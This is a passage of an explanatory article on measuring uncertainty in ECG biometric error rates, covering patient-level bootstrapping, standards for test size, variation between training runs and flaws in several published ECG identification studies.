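Repeated recordings from the same patient may not be independent, which makes the error rate less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. Suppose a test compares ten pairs of ECGs from each of 100 patients and finds an FRR of 9.2%. If the 1,000 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would be 7.6% to 11.2%. If each patient's ten pairs always passed or failed together, the test would provide only as much information as 100 independent comparisons, and the interval would be 5.0% to 16.5%. The interval for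 a real test would fall between these.

Even data from different patients may not be fully independent. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, point out that police photographs taken on one day may share a camera, a background and lighting. ECGs that one nurse records on one machine could be correlated for similar reasons.

### Resampling by patient

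The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many imitation tests from the real one. It works for dependent comparisons if the researchers draw patients rather than pairs. For a test of 90 patients, the steps are:

1. Draw 90 patients at random from the 90, returning each to the pool before the next draw. Some patients will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Collect the comparisons between the drawn patients. A patient drawn twice contributes every comparison with others twice. Leave out comparisons between two copies of the same patient.
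3. Calculate the FAR of this imitation test at the original threshold.
4. Repeat the first three steps at least 1,000 times, the minimum that ISO/IEC set for a 95% interval.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the interval.

For the FRR, researchers draw patients in the same way and take all the same-patient comparisons of each one.

Suppose a test of 90 patients produced 20 false matches among their 4,005 pairs, a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.5%. A formula that treats the pairs as independent gives an interval of 0.3% to 0.8%, regardless of which patients were involved in the errors. Now suppose one patient was involved in all 20. A bootstrap that resamples patients omits that patient from about 37% of its samples, which then have an FAR of zero. It includes the patient at least three times in about 8% of samples, which then have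 an FAR of roughly 1.5% or more. The resulting interval runs from 0% to about 1.7%.

Fogliato and colleagues examined a resampling method that draws patients but keeps each one's comparisons with everybody in the original test. This method accounts for chance in only one of the two people in each pair. Their formulas imply that in a large test it captures about a quarter of the true variance of the FAR, so its intervals are about half as wide as they should be. Adding a second round of resampling within each person's comparisons did not solve the problem.

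They also simulated two face-matching programs with the same true FAR of 10%, using 50 people with five images each. Three of the six methods they tried, including the two already mentioned, gave intervals that could have led a reader to conclude that one program was better.

The bootstrap that ISO/IEC describes draws a fresh set of other people for each sampled person. This method resembles the two-round version, so it probably also gives intervals that are too narrow when a few people cause most of the false matches.

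No form of bootstrap helps when errors are very rare. If a test found no errors, every imitation test drawn from it has none either, and the interval is 0% to 0%. Fogliato and colleagues recommend a formula called the Wilson interval, with an effective number of comparisons in place of the actual one:

effective number = FAR × (1 − FAR) ÷ variance of the measured FAR

The variance calculation has to allow for people who appear in several pairs, and the effective number of comparisons is never set below half the number of people. In the example with one troublesome patient, the 4,005 comparisons give only as much information as about 210 independent ones, and the interval for the error rate is about 0.1% to 2.7%. If there were no errors among 90 people, the effective number would be set to the minimum of 45, giving an upper limit of about 8%. The method did best overall in the experiments,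 although on police photographs its intervals sometimes contained the true rate less often than they should.

### What the standards ask of a test

ISO/IEC require a test group as large as practicable rather than a fixed number of people, and say that the number of people matters more than the number of attempts. Nobody whose recordings helped to develop the system may take part, and the time between a person's recordings must suit the intended use. Testers must also estimate the uncertainty of their results.

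The test report must state how many people took part and how many visits and attempts they made. It must also give their demographics, how testers recruited them, the time between recordings, the thresholds and any cases excluded from the analysis. ISO/IEC discourage summarising a system by its equal error rate (EER) or the area under its ROC curve. Testers must estimate the uncertainty, but reporting it is optional.

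The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies log-in technology, asks for tests on 25, 100 or 245 people, depending on the type and level of certification (*FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, 2025). Vendors that claim an FAR of 1 in 100,000 from their own data need 775 people. The table shows the upper limits on the FAR after a test with no false matches.

| People | Pairs | FAR to be shown | 80% limit | 95% limit |
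|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 1,650 |
| 245 | 29,890 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 775 | 299,925 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Laboratories use the 80% limit, 1.61/n, instead of the 95% limit, 3/n. The 80% limit falls below the true rate in about one test in five, compared with one in twenty for the 95% limit. The document argues that vendors will make their systems stricter than required to be sure of passing.

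Both limits in the table assume that every pair is independent, which ISO/IEC warns overstates the certainty. In the same calculation for the false rejection rate, the FIDO Alliance counts each person only once, even though each person makes ten attempts.

If a test finds errors, the laboratory uses the ISO/IEC bootstrap with at least 1,000 resamples. In a simulated test of 245 people with five attempts each, 23 false matches in 298,900 comparisons put the 80% upper confidence limit on the false match rate at 1 in 10,000. For the 95% limit to be 1 in 10,000, the system could have made only 17 false matches. The simulation scattered the errors at random over the comparisons, so no person caused an unusual share of them. If a few people had caused all 23, the upper limit should have been higher.

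FIDO also allows testers to collect all of a person's recordings in one visit. That would be a poor way to measure an ECG system's FRR, which can rise severalfold between sessions.

### How ECG tests compare

Many ECG papers use datasets that would be too small to support a FIDO claim of 1 in 10,000. Seják and colleagues note that commonly used datasets, including ECG-ID, MIT-BIH and PTB, have tens or hundreds of patients at most. PTB's 290 patients exceed the FIDO minimum of 245, but the cross-session test by Melzi and colleagues could use only 113 of them to measure the FRR. Even with no false rejections among those 113 patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on the FRR would be about 2.7%.

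Larger collections include the Prague collection that Seják and colleagues published, with 30,290 patients, and CODE-15%, with 233,479. But CODE-15% contains only 345,106 ECGs, so at least 52% of its patients have just one and can contribute to the FAR but not the FRR.

Scagnetto's Boston and Atlanta collections, with 63,895 and 118,756 patients, are also large enough to supply 30,000 pairs without using anyone twice. Even if all the Atlanta patients were paired this way, a network with an FAR of 1 in 10,000 would make only about six false acceptances, far short of 30. Testing the network on pairs that share no patients, as well as on all pairs, would still be a useful check.

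Tests of this size leave little random error in the FRR. If each of the 20,716 Trieste patients counted once, the April FRR of 3.3% would be uncertain by about a quarter of a percentage point either way. But a larger test does not remove bias in the choice of patients, as ISO/IEC point out, and the same network rejected 27.9% of correct claims in Atlanta. A random sample of 500 Atlanta patients with two ECGs each would have given an interval of about 24% to 32%, enough to show the hospital that the Trieste figure did not apply to its own patients.

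## What does an accuracy figure from a single training run show?

Training the same network design twice on the same data produces two different networks, which make somewhat different mistakes. A published accuracy often describes only one of them. A hospital that installs that network needs that network's error rates and can mostly ignore the results of other runs. A claim that one method beats another is about runs in general, so one run of each method cannot support it unless the gap is large.

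### Why two runs of one design differ

Training starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different final ones. The program feeds the network small groups of recordings in random order. Seják and colleagues train on a random sample of triplets, because their data contain too many to use them all. Many designs also use dropout, which switches off a randomly chosen share of the network's units at each training step so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. Scagnetto sets that share at 5%.

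Hardware adds a little more variation. Graphics processors can add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and because they round at every step, the totals can differ in the last digit. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

Training can also stop at different points in different runs. Scagnetto stops training when search accuracy on the validation patients has not improved by at least 0.1 percentage points for 20 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The run in the April 2026 study peaked at epoch 99, and another run would probably peak at a different epoch.

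A researcher can make most of this randomness repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Others can then reproduce the run, but its result may still be atypical.

Accuracy also depends on how patients happen to be divided into training, validation and test groups. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources of chance variation separately and found that redrawing the data tended to change results more than new starting weights did.

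### When a hospital will use this very network

After training, the weights stay fixed and dropout is off, so the same ECG always produces the same embedding, apart from rounding. The uncertainty in the network's measured error rates then depends mainly on the number and kind of patients in the test.

If a hospital trains a network further on its own ECGs, as Seják and colleagues suggest, it gets a new network to which the published error rates do not apply. The old threshold may also be unsuitable. In the invented system with bell-curve scores, a threshold of 0.409 gives an FAR of 0.1%. Suppose the different-patient scores from a new run have a standard deviation of 0.105 instead of 0.10. The same threshold then gives an FAR of 0.16%.

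Networks that perform alike on familiar kinds of data can also differ on unfamiliar kinds. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained medical-image networks that differed only in their random seeds. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images but differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

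Nobody seems to have checked how much results vary between training runs in ECG recognition. Scagnetto mentions only one training run in the April study, so the FRR of 27.9% in Atlanta probably comes from a single network. Another run with the same 3.3% in Trieste could have done noticeably better or worse in Atlanta.

### When a paper claims a better method

Suppose, as an invented example, that method A scores 97.1% and method B scores 97.6%, each from one run, and that repeated runs of either method vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of

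√(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57 points,

which is larger than the gap of 0.5. Two equally good methods would differ by at least 0.5 points in about 38% of such comparisons.

The gap could still be real and useful. Moving from 97.1% to 97.6% accuracy cuts the error rate from 2.9% to 2.4%, or 17% fewer errors. But even if B is better by 0.5 points on average, A would score higher in about one in five single-run comparisons.

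With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 0.25 points. A gap of 0.5 points would then arise by chance about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% limit. The researchers would need about eleven runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.5.

Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. Suppose that the division of patients alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.3 points to the total of 0.4, and that it affects both methods equally. If the researchers train A and B on the same division in each pair, this variation cancels out. The remaining standard deviation is √(0.4² − 0.3²) = 0.26 points per run, or 0.37 points for the difference within a pair. With five pairs, a gap of 0.5 points would then be barely significant at the 5% level.

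### Two close races between ECG networks

Seják and colleagues repeated runs when they tuned ElectroCardioGuard, and reported each design's AUC with a standard error. The best design of the embedding network had an AUC of 0.9516 (standard error 0.0015) and the next best 0.9507 (standard error 0.0011), a difference too small to tell the two apart.

A standard error is the standard deviation across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs, and the paper does not report how many runs it used. A standard error of 0.0015 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.003 with five runs, or about 0.007 with 20. A hospital planning to train its own copy needs to know how much single runs vary, and it cannot calculate that from the standard error alone.

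They also used a one-tailed test to compare the best setting for each design choice with the best alternative. A one-tailed test requires researchers to predict the winner in advance, but they had picked it from the same results. When two settings are equally good, this gives a "significant" result about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Doubling the p-values corrects for this.

The large effects remain clearly significant after the correction. For example, the advantage of rescaling the signal had a p-value of 0.00000003. The evidence for continuing to adjust the embedding network in the second phase of training is weaker, since the correction raises its p-value from 0.037 to 0.074. Seják and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether this step helps.

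Their final comparison was a search test on PTB-XL, where ElectroCardioGuard found the right patient 58.3% of the time and the best earlier network 57.7%. Both figures have a margin of ±0.6 points, and Seják and colleagues say the difference is not significant. They describe the margin as a 95% confidence interval but do not explain what they repeated to get it. It cannot include the chance variation from which patients were tested, because that alone gives a margin of about ±2.1 points in a test of 2,111 patients.

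The lead is about 13 patients. The earlier network's test used an older version of PTB-XL with 16 more eligible patients. If that network had failed on all 16, leaving them out would raise its score to 58.1%.

Results for each patient would allow a sharper comparison, because only patients on whom the two networks disagree help to separate them. If each network had identified about 200 patients that the other missed, a lead of 13 would be well within chance. If they had disagreed on only 17 patients and the new network was right about 15 of them, the same lead would be convincing evidence that this trained network was better on such patients, though not that it would still be better if training were repeated.

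The claim about size is much stronger than the claim about accuracy. ElectroCardioGuard has about 131,000 parameters, and the earlier network has at least 760 times as many. Even if the two are equally accurate, the smaller one is still useful to a hospital with ordinary computers.

Thentu, Cordeiro and colleagues, in *ECG biometric using 2D Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, compared six existing image networks adapted to ECGs. On PTB, MobileNetV2 identified 99.47% of heartbeats correctly, and the next two networks each identified 99.34%. The data had roughly 40 heartbeats per person from 290 people, so the gap is about 15 heartbeats in 11,600. The results include no measure of spread.

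However, MobileNetV2 also came first on the other three collections. If the six networks were equally good, the same one would come first on all four by luck about once in 216 times. Its four first places are better evidence that it is the best network than any of the gaps in accuracy. This evidence applies to the training settings that Thentu and colleagues used for all six networks, and tuning each network separately might change the order.

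### When the margin of error measures something else

In the April 2026 study, Scagnetto reports averages and confidence intervals over several seeds, but none of the intervals measures how the results would vary if the network were trained again. Six seeds drew different samples of Atlanta patients for the tests of gallery size. Other seeds, three or five depending on the test, changed which patients were used to fit the small formula that estimates whether the top candidate is right.

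Even these limited repeats showed that accuracy can vary widely between patient samples. Scagnetto tried ten values for one setting of a score-adjustment method and fitted the formula on three samples of patients for each value. With the setting at 6, the formula's yes-or-no predictions averaged 96.5% accuracy, with an interval less than one point wide. At 7, the average was 90.8% and the interval ran from 67% to 115%.

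Scagnetto explains that the impossible upper limit comes from the method for calculating intervals. The numbers are consistent with two fits at about 96% and one at about 80%. The top candidate was right in 80% of these searches, so a formula that always predicted "right" would also score 80%. One of the three fits therefore seems to have failed, and a researcher who made only one fit would have had a two in three chance of missing this.

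A narrow interval can also make a figure look more reliable than it is. In the study's main table, the system answered 35.7% of the Atlanta searches at 90% confidence, with an error rate of 3.31%. In the supplementary table that should hold the matching intervals, it answered 85.3% of searches, with an interval of 85.2% to 85.4%, and 0.18% of answers were wrong. The two tables may describe different versions of the formula, but Scagnetto does not explain the difference. The narrow interval shows only that the result changed little when the patients were redrawn.

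Al-Jibreen, Al-Ahmadi and colleagues (2024), in *Person identification with arrhythmic ECG signals using deep convolution neural network*, trained a classifier on people's normal heartbeats and tested it on the same people's abnormal ones. They report its accuracy on each of four types of abnormal beat with a margin they don't explain, such as 88.89% ± 0.3172, but give no margins for six networks they compare it with.

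The margins are probably not a spread between runs. All four match the standard deviation of a list of answers scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, which is approximately

√(p × (1 − p)),

where p is the accuracy written as a fraction. For 88.89%, this gives 0.314, and the usual correction for a sample of 54 raises it to 0.3172. The margin follows from the accuracy itself, so it adds nothing about what would happen in another run.

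The 88.89% and the best rival's 90.74% also seem to be 48 and 49 correct answers out of 54, a difference of one heartbeat. Al-Jibreen and colleagues average the four types equally, so each of those 54 heartbeats moves their average by almost half a point. They lead the best rival by 93.81% to 92.03%, a gap that four such heartbeats could close.

### Why error rates at strict thresholds probably vary more

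Researchers who report the spread between training runs often give it for accuracy or AUC. A hospital that wants a low FAR needs the spread of the FRR at that FAR, and there is little direct evidence on it. The FRR varied across Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero's five runs, but this is weak evidence because their test was so small that each false rejection raised the FRR by almost two percentage points.

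The invented system with bell-curve scores shows why a strict FRR is likely to be unstable. The two runs in the table differ only in the spread of the different-patient scores, which is 5% wider in run 2.

| | EER | FRR at FAR 1 in 1,000 | FRR at FAR 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2.3% | 10.1% | 19.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.5% | 12.1% | 23.3% |

The EER rises by 0.2 points and the FRR at the strictest setting by 3.6 points. The threshold for a very low FAR depends on the few highest-scoring strangers. If their scores rise slightly, the threshold has to rise too, and it then rejects more same-patient comparisons.

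In real networks, another training run could change the shape of both score curves, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a small spread in accuracy or EER across runs does not guarantee a stable FRR at an FAR of 1 in 10,000.

### Choosing the best run on the test data

Suppose researchers train one design several times, test every run on the same test patients and publish the highest accuracy. The result is too high on average, because the winner was partly lucky. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points between runs, the expected gain is:

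| Runs tried | Expected gain of the best run over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 points |
| 5 | 0.47 points |
| 10 | 0.62 points |
| 20 | 0.75 points |

In the invented example, ten tries would lift method A from 97.1% to about 97.7%, enough to beat a single run of method B.

The same bias arises when researchers choose the best epoch or setting by its test accuracy. Picking the best of 100 epochs usually inflates the reported accuracy less than picking the best of 100 separate runs, because successive epochs produce similar networks. As with thresholds, researchers can avoid this bias by making the choice on patients outside the test set. Scagnetto chose the stopping point this way, and Seják and colleagues tuned their design on development data.

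Seják and colleagues used all of PTB-XL for their final search test, although they had already used half of it for tuning. They explain that they chose the design with the highest minimum AUC across three collections, and that PTB-XL never had the lowest AUC. This is a sound defence, because the PTB-XL ECGs never determined which design they chose.

Scagnetto tried about 90 settings for the score adjustments on the same 10,000 Atlanta patients used for the final result. This probably introduced little bias, because the right patient ranked first in 79.87% to 80.05% of searches under each of eight neighbouring settings. Choosing the best of these eight added at most 0.2 percentage points to the 2.4-point gain over the unadjusted scores.

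Selecting what the test includes can distort an accuracy figure far more. In their abstract, Al-Jibreen and colleagues report 93.81% accuracy on arrhythmic heartbeats, but this covers only four of the nine types of abnormal beat they examined. They chose these four after earlier tests suggested that they harmed recognition less. On all the types together, the same network identified 29.17% of heartbeats correctly.

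### A figure of 99.7%, read line by line

Yuniarti, Rizal and Lim (2024) report in the abstract of *Single heartbeat ECG authentication* that their network scored more than 99.6% on mixed datasets. The largest combined four public collections and had 218 people.

The title refers to authentication, but the test was a closed-set search among people in the training data, so the accuracy does not show how the network would handle a false identity claim.

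The heartbeats were also unusually regular. Yuniarti and colleagues picked eight normal-looking beats by eye, calculated the average and standard deviation of their lengths, and discarded every beat whose length was more than one standard deviation from the average. If beat lengths followed a bell curve, this would remove about a third of the beats.

They first ran a five-fold test on the remaining beats, training the network five times and holding back a different fifth of the data each time. The accuracy for the 218 people was 93.38%, which the abstract omits. They don't report how much the accuracy varied across the five trainings.

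The number of heartbeats per person ranged from 15 to 823, so the researchers then evened out the numbers with SMOTE, which creates artificial heartbeats by blending a real one with a similar one from the same person. The table shows how the accuracy changed.

| Heartbeats per person | Accuracy for 218 people |
|---|---|
| Uneven, 15 to 823, all real | 93.38% |
| 224 each, some artificial | 93.02% |
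| 823 each, mostly artificial | 99.7% |

At 823 heartbeats per person, about 73% of the 179,000 heartbeats would be artificial. For someone with 15 real beats, the other 808 are blends of those 15.

The effect on the result depends on when the researchers created the blends. If they set the test beats aside first, the test contained only real beats and the improvement is genuine. If they created the blends first and then divided everything at random, many test beats were blends of beats the network had seen in training, which are easy to recognise. The methods section is unclear about the order, but it describes dividing the balanced datasets into training, validation and test sets, which suggests that the blending came first.

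Yuniarti and colleagues describe no repeated runs for their 99.7% accuracy. A test on a fifth of the 179,000 heartbeats would include about 36,000, and a formula that treats them as independent would give a margin of error of only ±0.06 percentage points. The figure therefore looks precise, but the largest doubt is about how the researchers built the test, and more heartbeats or repeated runs would not resolve it.

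Small inconsistencies also make the last digits hard to trust. For the 90 people in ECG-ID, the accuracy is 99.88% in the results table and 99.77% in the comparison with earlier work. For a mixed set of 173 people, it is 99.74% in the tables and 99.94% in the text. Some of these figures may come from different runs, or may be mistakes.

In that comparison, the best earlier single-heartbeat result on ECG-ID is 97.28%, so the new method ranks first with 99.77% but would rank second with its five-fold figure on real beats, 95.69%. The 93.38% for 218 people is the safer estimate of what the network can do, but it was still measured on heartbeats from the same people, and mostly the same recording sessions, as the training data.

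### Comparisons with copied figures

Yuniarti and colleagues took the accuracies of competing methods from earlier papers, which had used different people or heartbeat segments. Such comparisons are common, and they mix chance variation from a single training run with differences in the test.

In a 2026 paper, Balkheer and colleagues ranked their own method by its training accuracy. They credited two rival networks, Inception and SqueezeNet, with accuracies of 78.45% and 69.41%. Al-Jibreen and colleagues report the same figures for networks trained on normal heartbeats and tested on abnormal ones. The ranking therefore seems to compare the method's accuracy on its own training data with its rivals' accuracy on a deliberately hard test.

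It would be difficult to repeat the work and measure the variation between runs, because Balkheer and colleagues report conflicting training settings. They report training for 128 epochs with 32 samples at a time in the text, but for 50 epochs with five at a time in a table. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, also differs between the text and the table by a factor of 100.

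The accuracy reported for a single network can vary within a paper by enough to change how it ranks against others. Al-Jibreen and colleagues give their accuracy on normal heartbeats as 99.28%, 99.58% and 99.6% in different places. Their comparison with earlier papers uses 99.58%, which is higher than the best rival's 99.4%, but 99.28% would have been lower. In another table, where they ran the other networks themselves, two of those scored 99.29% and 99.32%, so the three are practically tied.

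### What researchers should report

A paper that claims a better method should report the number of runs, because a standard error is hard to interpret without it. It should also state what changed between runs, such as the seed, the division of patients or both, and give the mean and standard deviation, preferably with the result of every run. For a hospital, the most useful information is how much the FAR and FRR vary between runs at a threshold chosen on development data.

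Researchers should train the rival methods themselves, on the same patients and with the same amount of tuning, and compare the methods in pairs. They should also report how many designs and settings they tried.

If the researchers plan to release a network, they should choose the run by its validation results and report that run's test results alongside the average across runs. A hospital needs both figures to know the error rates of the network it installs and to judge how much a retrained version might differ.

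Computing time is a weak reason not to repeat the training of networks this size. Seják and colleagues report that no training took more than 18 hours, so ten runs would take at most about a week on one graphics card. Al-Jibreen and colleagues trained their network in 58 minutes, so ten runs would take less than ten hours.
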